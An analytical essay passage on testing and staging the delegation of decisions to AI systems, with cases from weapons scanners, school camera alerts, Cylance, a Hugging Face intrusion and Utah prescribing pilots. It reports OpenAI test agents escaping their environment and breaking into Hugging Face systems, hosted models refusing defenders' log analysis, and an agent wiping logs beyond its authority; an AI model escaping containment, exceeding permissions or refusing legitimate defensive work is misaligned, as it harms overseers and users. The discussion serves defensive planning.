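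New York City had some evidence about the gates before it tried them in the subway. It had installed them at a Bronx hospital in 2022, where they raised 50,000 alarms in 194,000 scans over seven months. As Del Valle reported in The Verge, 85% of those alarms were false. The police then ran a 30-day trial at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. They reported 2,749 scans and 118 false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans also found 12 knives, as City Limits reported. If each knife set off one alarm, the two sets of results compare like this:

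| | Hospital, 2022 | Subway, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| Alarms | 50,000 | 130 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | 22% | 4.3% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 15% | 9% |

The gates raised far fewer false alarms per scan in the subway than at the hospital, but a smaller share of the subway alarms were real because the base rate was lower. Real finds made up only 0.4% of scans in the subway, compared with nearly 4% at the hospital. At the subway's false alarm rate, a station with 10,000 passengers a day would carry out about 430 needless searches daily.

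City & State (2024) reported that the Legal Aid Society called the trial a failure. The false alarms support that view better than the failure to find guns does, because there may have been no guns to find. The four-sentence police statement did not reveal how many riders had refused a search, and someone with a gun could have refused or used another entrance. The published figures do not provide a miss rate. But the city deserves some credit because the police ran the trial before signing any contract for the subway.

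Many schools had bought Evolv's scanners because of the company's advertising. In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists the disputed claims, including that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and cut staffing costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and had often flagged harmless items. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the charge as making "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness.

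The FTC said the settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. It included no fine or admission of guilt, according to Cera and Koppelman in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, and some schools kept their scanners. Keeping them may be reasonable if they deter people who don't know how often they miss weapons, but it is a poor choice if the school has stopped other searches because it believes the scanners find everything.

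A school could have tested the gate in an afternoon. With the gate set to the sensitivity the school planned to use, staff could have carried several kinds of knives through it in ordinary school bags, then carried the same bags through without knives. If the gate misses one knife in five, 20 independent passes with a knife have a 99% chance of including at least one miss.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

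On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, then handcuffed and searched them, according to the teenagers' lawsuit. A camera system called Omnilert had flagged a possible gun in the hand of one of them, Taki Allen, who had been eating crisps. People had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

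Baltimore County's school district began using Omnilert in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by the following spring. The software searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. The announcement in Campus Security Today, *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023), offered round-the-clock monitoring and a near-instant response. Neither the district's statement on the incident nor Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) gives an error rate from before the rollout.

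The software did not summon the police by itself. Omnilert's own staff first reviewed what it had flagged, and the district's safety office then had to confirm an alert before calling the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department official reviewed it and cancelled it |
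| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The district sent alerts to principals only to keep them informed. Kenwood's principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that anyone doing this on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the principal had sent the school's officer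 a screenshot of the original alert, which would not have shown the cancellation.

Government Technology (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but maintained that the system had responded as designed. This fairly describes the first two minutes, when the software flagged a doubtful case and people corrected it. But Omnilert's staff had also looked at the picture and passed it on, and the design of the messages contributed to the principal's mistake.

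The teenagers' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was narrower. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the district required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would need the police. Not all the others were errors, since some were replica guns or objects worth a second look. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a firearm. That score is a very poor guide to whether an alert needs an armed response.

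The district could have found the fault that brought the police by running a drill in which it sent out an alert, cancelled it and watched whether anyone still acted on it. No test of the software would have caught the fault. The drill would need repeating, because such slips are rare. If 3,000 cancelled alerts had each gone to 15 people, there would have been 45,000 opportunities to overlook a cancellation, and one oversight is enough to send armed officers to a school. A more reliable remedy is to replace the picture with the cancellation, so that anyone who opens the alert sees it was cancelled. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers.

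The inspector general could not confirm that principals had attended the training they were supposed to, because the district supplied no attendance records. The district retrained its administrators in November 2025.

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. The complaint, filed in May 2026, alleges that the company's software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting. It also alleges that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera position, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. No court has established these allegations. If they are true, a district could have discovered the limits by testing its own cameras with a replica gun.

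### Cylance's antivirus

Some systems fail after they have passed ordinary tests. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced that they had defeated the machine-learning model at the centre of Cylance's antivirus program. The model classified altered versions of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 as harmless, as well as close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

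Customers had let this model decide which programs could run on their computers. Independent laboratories had provided some evidence that it worked, but they had tested the product only on malware already in circulation.

BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance earlier that year, replied that the technique was not a universal bypass and worked against one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company corrected its cloud service and promised an update for customers' computers within days. Its reply is reasonable as far as it goes. Other components might have stopped some of the files, so Skylight's figure is not the miss rate of the whole product. But a buyer who had chosen the product for its learned model would want to know how much protection remained without it. An adaptive test of the complete product, with outside testers free to study it as Skylight did,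 would have measured that protection before criminals could look for ways around it.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stole credentials. Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warning signs from the daily noise in its security data, and this triage first revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

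The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The company was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and searched for material that would help them solve their tasks. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

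Learned triage therefore detected a fast and unusual attacker. The agents worked over a weekend, and Hugging Face says only that it detected them the following week, so the speed of detection is unclear. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the signal from this intrusion may not have. Hugging Face has not published the triage system's miss rate or false-alarm rate, and one detected intrusion can't establish either.

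The team wanted language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models that ran on the providers' computers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days.

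An accuracy test can easily miss a model's refusals to handle attack code. Suppose a team asks a hosted model about 1,000 alerts a month. Ten contain code from real attacks, and the model refuses to discuss those ten. It has answered 99% of requests, and all its answers may have been right. During an intrusion, nearly every request contains attack code, so the model becomes unavailable just when the team needs it. An availability requirement should therefore include a separate figure for material from real attacks. A team can measure this by replaying the logs of an old incident or a practice intrusion and counting each refusal as a failure.

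Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but The Stack found a statement that helps explain such refusals. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had deliberately set the safety classifiers on its newly re-released models to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. A provider that fears helping an attacker has good reason to choose such a threshold, but the resulting false alarms hinder defenders, who have no say in the threshold.

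"You can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads," Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue's business depends on open models, and the company's own disclosure is more careful. In it, Hugging Face writes that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own "vetted and ready before an incident". The company also shared its experience with the providers, but reported no change in their safeguards at the time. OpenAI's later plan of action covers containment, monitoring, alignment and its own incident response. These measures concern keeping its models under control and do not address the refusals that defenders meet.

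Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs within Hugging Face's systems. If a hosted model had accepted the logs, the company using it would have given the same credentials to another firm during a break-in.

But an open model has its own risks. Attack logs can contain prompt injections, which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, rarely resisted in Kurakin and colleagues' test. A model that reads these logs should therefore have no means of sending anything out or changing any system. GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when the team had to rely on it in an emergency. OpenAI has records of what its agents did, so anyone with both sets of logs could now count what the model's reconstruction left out, a check that is rarely possible.

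On 27 June a monitoring tool correctly flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the agents under test, but they misjudged how serious it was and let the evaluation continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal server, so they shut it down and tightened its restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its models with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

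### How the failures differ

| Case | What the system decided | How it failed | What would have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Which customers staff should confront | False alarms | Counting false matches during the pilot |
| Evolv in schools | Who could enter without a search | Misses and false alarms | Carrying knives and ordinary bags through the gate |
| Baltimore County | Which camera images people should review | A false alarm, then a broken handover between people | A drill with a cancelled alert |
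| Cylance | Which programs could run | Misses, once attackers adapted | An adaptive test |
| Hugging Face | What the intruder had done | Refusals | Replaying logs from an old attack |

Ordinary testing would have been enough for Rite Aid and for the schools that bought Evolv's gates, though not for the other three, and it would have cost very little compared with the harm. Baltimore County and Hugging Face had bigger problems than the model's verdicts. Baltimore County had to find out what people do with a verdict after someone withdraws it, and Hugging Face had to find out whether it would get a verdict at all.

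The public record probably contains too few misses, because a miss often stays hidden unless serious harm follows, while the victim of a false alarm can complain, as Rite Aid's customers did for years. Successes are even harder to find. Baltimore County officials said they had seen Omnilert help prevent bad outcomes, but their statement gave no examples. Omnilert says more than 600 schools use its software, but two lawsuits among that many schools are not enough to estimate how often it raises false alarms or misses real threats.

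These five cases show how delegation can fail but not how often it does. Hugging Face's triage detected an intrusion, but outsiders learned of this only because the intrusion was serious enough for the company to disclose.

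## Deciding before the evidence is complete, and granting authority in stages

The company whose staff report 100 attacks a month would need 30 months to collect the 3,000 needed to test whether the agent misses no more than 0.1% of them. The directors can have the analysts keep judging email until then, give all of that work to the agent now, or give the agent a small part and use the results to decide what to give it next.

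### Reasons to delegate early

Attackers are getting faster, and a response that waits for a person may come too late. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for loosening the restraints on AI so that defenders can detect and remove threats at machine speed. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defence and so has an interest in this conclusion, but others share the premise. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), attackers are automating key parts of their work, such as hiding from security software, and an AI agent is useful to them if it beats people at just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The essay adds that nobody knows whether AI will help attack or defence more overall.

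Speed is a good reason to let a system cut off an infected laptop within seconds, but a poor reason to let it close reports of harmless email, which can stay open until the afternoon without causing harm.

The existing process may also be worse than an untested system. In Dropzone AI's survey, more than half of alerts never got an investigation, so an agent that read them would often replace nothing at all. Shlegeris (2024), in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, takes this argument furthest. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops ways to supervise AI systems that might not be trustworthy, and the essay applies similar methods to employees who might be spies. Shlegeris has a professional interest in such methods but no security product to sell. The essay proposes four uses of AI that would take too much labour if people had to do them:

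- An AI reads every command that employees type, blocks the most suspicious ones and flags others for review.
- Employees lose the power to run administrative commands and ask an AI administrator in plain English instead, which makes it harder to slip in a carefully written harmful command.
- An AI writes the long lists of what each program may do, which few companies outside the military have the patience to write.
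- An AI investigates every automatic warning, including those that analysts have no time for.

The first and last add a check without removing one. If the AI fails completely, the company is roughly where it was before, provided its staff haven't become less careful. The second moves power from people to the AI, so a failure can do harm that was impossible before. A company can therefore add a check on much weaker evidence than it would need to replace one.

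Shlegeris calls jailbreaks "a crucial problem" but points out that an insider can't keep trying, because the company may catch and dismiss them after the first failure. If each try succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed try exposes the insider with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*]

With *s* at 1% and *d* at 50%, this is only 2%, whereas someone who can keep trying without consequences will almost certainly succeed eventually. The argument is much weaker for email, because a criminal who uses throwaway addresses loses nothing when a message fails. Shlegeris admits that even a spy can practise at home on public models. The essay also assumes that the AI is not trying to cause harm, and Shlegeris is "very unsure" whether these methods would radically reduce security risk overall.

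A third reason to start early is that some evidence comes only from use. A company can learn how a system judges today's attacks by recording its verdicts without acting on them, but this can't show how attackers will adapt, because they have no reason to adapt to verdicts that have no effect. However, a company learns from use only what it measures. According to US regulators, Rite Aid used face recognition for eight years without finding out how often the technology misidentified people.

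### Reasons to wait

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends using AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies consider current tests of agents immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, the tests cover only some of the conditions of real use, and agents may behave differently during evaluation. Until testing improves, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

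Read literally, this limit would rule out the email agent, which reads confidential messages all day. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging, describing agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as assurance improves. The two documents are compatible if the May limit applies to the start of a deployment, but neither gives an error rate at which a company may go further. The agencies also have a reason to be cautious, since a breach reflects badly on them but a private company's unread alerts do not.

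The strongest reason to wait is that every copy of an AI agent shares the same flaws, so an adaptive attacker who finds a message that deceives one copy may be able to reuse it against every company that uses the agent. If each company relied on its own analysts, the attacker would have to start again with each team. A popular product therefore gives attackers more reason to search for flaws, although it probably also receives more testing.

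People may also lose the ability to take back work they have given to AI systems. In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin argues that removing people from the loop creates a single point of failure, and that people have to rebuild the systems after a breach. He accepts automatic containment in the first seconds of an attack. Durbin runs the Information Security Forum, a membership body that develops security practices for large companies and benefits when companies decide they need more governance. He offers no measurements of how well people cope when the tools fail. Analysts' skills might last for years without practice or fade within months, and a company can find out by testing its own analysts.

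### An invented case

Suppose a company faces 100 serious attacks a year and its analysts miss 40 of them. An AI system would miss ten. The directors think there is a one-in-ten chance that attackers find a flaw in the system at the start of the year, in which case it would miss 95. The average number of misses is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 95 = 18.5

This is less than half of what the analysts miss. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, the system does better on average as long as

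10 + 85*p* < 40

which holds until *p* reaches about 35%. The directors' estimate could be three times too low without changing the answer.

But the calculation assumes that attackers send 100 attacks whether or not they have found a flaw. Attackers who found one would more likely send as many as they could. If they send *N* attacks in a year with a flaw, the average number of misses is 9 + 0.095*N*, which passes 40 when *N* exceeds about 326. Above that number, the analysts are better even on average, because the extra attacks would not have come without the flaw.

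The average also does not show how bad the worst year could be. Suppose the company would go bankrupt if more than 50 attacks succeeded in a year. It would survive with the analysts, but with the system it would have a 10% chance of bankruptcy each year, or 41% over five years. With that risk, the company should not hand over all the work to the system, however good the average is.

Limits on the system's authority can change this:

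| Arrangement | Successful attacks, no flaw | Successful attacks, flaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts decide everything | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| System decides everything | 10 | 95 | 18.5 |
| System decides a fifth of cases, analysts the rest | 34 | 51 | 35.7 |
| System decides everything, and the company undoes half of the misses before they do harm | 5 | 47.5 | 9.3 |
| System decides everything, but the company notices a flaw after a month and returns the work to analysts | 10 | 45 | 13.5 |

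Capping the system's scope limits the damage in proportion. If the system decides a share *s* of the cases, a year with a flaw brings 40 + 55*s* successful attacks, so the company stays at or below 50 only if *s* is at most 18%. A share of one fifth would slightly exceed that limit. Under such a cap, the average number of successful attacks is barely lower than the analysts' average.

Undoing half of the misses would bring even the worst year below 50. The company might do this by checking recent messages against new warnings every hour and removing malicious ones from mailboxes. The same procedure would reduce the analysts' figure from 40 to 20, but it matters more for the system because the company could not survive the system's worst year without it.

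Noticing the flaw quickly is almost as valuable, but it depends on the analysts. If lack of practice has raised their miss rate from 40% to 60%, the company suffers 63 successful attacks instead of 45 in the year with a flaw, and it fails.

### Four stages

A company can raise a system's authority in stages, so that it collects evidence while a mistake is still cheap. The email company, with its 1,000 reports and 100 attacks a month, might use this scheme:

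| Stage | What the system may do | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record a verdict on every report, which nobody acts on | Written limits on both error rates, and no way for the system to send data out |
| Advice | Show analysts its verdict after they have recorded their own | Three months of shadow running with no more misses than the analysts had on the same reports |
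| Undoable action | Close reports and quarantine messages, at first for at most 150 reports a month | Both error limits met at one threshold, an adaptive test, and a drill in which staff reverse a wrong closure within an hour |
| Irreversible action | Delete messages or wipe machines | Evidence for a limit based on the worst case, or a person's approval of each action |

Shadow running is the least disruptive way to gather evidence, because the analysts carry on as before while each month adds 100 attacks to the sample. The company still has to protect the system, because it reads the same confidential mail as it would if it were in charge.

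Having the AI system advise analysts can do more harm than shadow running, although it looks like the cautious next step. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw a wrong verdict first were more likely to miss the attack. Analysts' agreement with a verdict they have already seen is also poor evidence that the verdict was right. Requiring analysts to record their own opinion before they see the verdict reduces both problems. A company that can't enforce this would do better to go straight from shadow running to letting the system take a small number of reversible actions.

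In the third stage, the company could double the cap on cases every quarter if audits find nothing wrong. Adding cases is different from adding customers. Anthropic learned more about its product when it offered auto mode as a preview in March and made it the default in August, but each new customer still had no evidence of how auto mode would perform on their own work.

Few systems should operate at the last stage without a person approving each action. The Five Eyes agencies advise against letting agents take high-impact actions alone. They say designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that chose could exempt any action. The company can often avoid this decision by making the action reversible. If the system copies a laptop's disk before wiping it, the owner loses a morning to a false alarm rather than a year's work.

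At every stage, the company should log the message, the verdict and score, the system's version and instructions, the action taken, and whether and when anyone reversed it. The log should cover reports the system closed as well as those it left open, so that someone can check later for threats it missed. The agencies recommend keeping the log where the agent can't write to it, and they illustrate the risk with an invented example. An agent with broad access to company devices is asked to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both, although the person asking has no authority over the logs, and evidence of an intrusion could be lost.

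### Writing the decision down

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published by SANS, gives companies a form for recording such decisions. Each row covers one security workflow and gives each kind of action one of five levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
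| Conditional | The AI acts alone within limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits afterwards |

Delegation begins at the step from Supervised to Conditional, which Zeltser considers the largest increase in authority because the AI then starts to act without approval.

The matrix also gives every grant of autonomy an expiry date. This is its most useful feature, because authority returns to the company unless it renews the grant, rather than staying with the system by default. Each row names the events that would end the grant early. Zeltser's example is the system removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

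How well that trigger works depends on the volume of mail. If the agent removes 3,000 messages a quarter and 0.01% of the removals are wrong, it has about a 4% chance of setting off the trigger in any quarter. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 80%, so the trigger separates a good agent from a bad one fairly well. But if the agent removes 30,000 messages a quarter, even a 0.01% error rate gives it an 80% chance of setting off the trigger. The trigger also counts only false alarms, which people complain about, so a company needs a separate trigger for misses and has to search for them itself.

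### Audits and planted attacks

An auditor can look for misses by reading a random sample of closed alerts. If 0.1% of the closed alerts are misses, an auditor who reads 500 has only a 39% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), so the audit will probably find nothing. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 120 hours at 2.4 minutes each.

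Random audits are much better at detecting a collapse in performance. If attackers find a flaw and the email agent closes 95 of the month's 100 attacks along with about 810 harmless reports, more than 10% of the closed reports are malicious. An auditor who reads 50 of them has a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one attack. Even an auditor who overlooks 40% of attacks has a 96% chance of recognising one. This audit takes two hours a month, and every company that delegates should do it.

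Reading a random sample of closed reports is unlikely to catch an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent only against a few valuable targets. If one of 900 closed reports is a $500,000 fraud, a random sample of 50 has about a 6% chance of including it. The auditor can improve the odds by reading more of the reports that the agent closed with low confidence, or that concern people who can approve payments. Some of the sample should still be random, because a message that causes the agent to make a mistake may also raise its confidence.

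The company therefore also needs to plant attacks among the incoming reports, as it can do to test its analysts, and keep the list secret from the agent and its vendor. Suppose the agent normally misses 10% of attacks, and the company plants 50 a month and withdraws the agent's authority if it misses 12 or more of them. An agent that still misses 10% would lose its authority by chance about once in 26 years, while one whose miss rate has risen to 40% would lose it in the first month more than 99% of the time.

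Planted attacks reveal only the flaws they exercise. A set of 50 old phishing emails would not reveal that the system is vulnerable to a new way of hiding text in a calendar invitation. The company should keep updating the set and use the random audit to look for kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

### Returning authority to people

The company should decide in advance what takes authority away, because managers who have just cut the analyst team will find reasons to wait for more data. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The email company could return all decisions to analysts if any of these things happened:

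- The agent misses at least 12 of the 50 planted attacks in a month.
- The random audit finds three or more attacks among 50 closed reports.
- The agent tries to quarantine more messages in an hour than its cap allows.
- The vendor changes the model without notice.
- The grant of authority expires and nobody has renewed it.

A trigger is useless if nobody can do the agent's work after it fires. At 2.4 minutes each, 1,000 reports a month take about 40 hours, so the company must be able to free one analyst for one week a month. Durbin recommends exercises in which the tools are wrong, slow or compromised. For one such exercise each quarter, the company could switch the agent off for a day, have the analysts judge the reports unaided, and plant attacks among the reports to measure how many they miss. If their miss rate has risen since the last exercise, they need more practice, and the company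 should lower the agent's cap until they have had it.

Attackers who know the triggers might set them off to overload the analysts before the real attack. A reported message should therefore stay in quarantine until an analyst has read the report.

### What a new version resets

Zeltser treats a significant change to the model as grounds for reopening the decision, because the company granted the agent autonomy based on its performance with the old model. After the change, the company still knows how many attacks it receives, what errors cost, how often its analysts miss attacks and how fast they can reverse a closure, but it loses its direct evidence about the agent's error rates and resistance to adaptive attackers.

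The old results still support the new version, but less strongly. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure before testing that the old version's miss rate was at most 0.05%, but is only 50% sure of this for the new version. The conservative Bayesian method then requires nearly four times as many test attacks on the new version to support the 0.1% limit.

Comparing the two versions takes much less work. The company runs the new version in shadow while the old one still makes the decisions, and analysts read only the reports on which the versions disagree. If there are 30 such reports among the month's 1,000, reading those 30 shows which version made fewer errors that month. The comparison doesn't reveal attacks that both versions missed, so the company also has to rerun its stored attacks and repeat the adaptive test.

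Refusing all updates would preserve the evidence but leave the company with an old model, which attackers can usually break more easily. A reasonable rule is to run a new version in shadow mode for a month and then start it on a small cap. The vendor would have to give notice of updates and keep the old version running in the meantime, so a buyer should ask for both in the contract.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

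Utah has published the numbers for a staged scheme that lets AI prescribe medicine, though prescribing isn't a security function. A state office can suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A year later, the state approved a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne.

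The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's stages, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes Nolla's. The last two rows below apply the rule of three, assuming one independent decision per patient and no harmful errors:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
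|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Each week |
| Upper limit on the error rate after the first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper limit after the second stage | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's AI moves to the next stage with less evidence, which may be reasonable because it can only choose from a short list of skin treatments. Doctronic's list has more than 170 drugs, including blood thinners and heart medicines.

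Several limits on Doctronic's AI don't depend on its judgement. It can't start or change a treatment, renew a controlled substance or supply more than 90 days of medicine at a time. It has to pass unclear cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. Doctronic reports each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often physicians agreed with it. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

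The scheme's main weakness is that it has no published pass mark. The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but doesn't specify how high that rate must be before the next stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state requires "consistent safety", which leaves a lot to its judgement. The agreement also doesn't require the count to restart when the model changes, although Doctronic promises regular updates and plans to use patients' outcomes in training. The model may therefore change between the first patient and the 1,250th.

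Early results show why a pass mark matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first 250 patients followed that pattern with one request each, physicians would have disputed about 16 of 180 renewals. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how serious the disputes were and how often two physicians would disagree about the same requests. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disputed cases no worse than "minor-to-moderate". However, Doctronic supplied that analysis, and its own physicians do the reviews.

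According to the same update, outside testers found possible weaknesses under adversarial use. The office replied that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That is a sensible answer about ordinary patients, but it does not cover someone who studies the system to obtain drugs. The ban on controlled substances protects against such a person better than any agreement rate does.

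In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but critics also worried about the third. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to work independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the scheme a flawed regulatory playbook. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, was more favourable in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, pointing to the staged reviews and the automatic referral of complex cases. The state has since announced partnerships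 with outside evaluators (Utah Department of Commerce, *Commerce News & Announcements*), which could make later results less dependent on the companies.

The third stage has the same difficulty as an audit of closed alerts. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is harmful. A physician who reviews 5% to 10% of them has a 5% to 10% chance each month of seeing a harmful one, so finding the first would take 10 to 20 months on average. Patients and pharmacists would probably notice some errors sooner. A security team can't count on that help, because an attacker whose message gets through has good reason not to reveal it.
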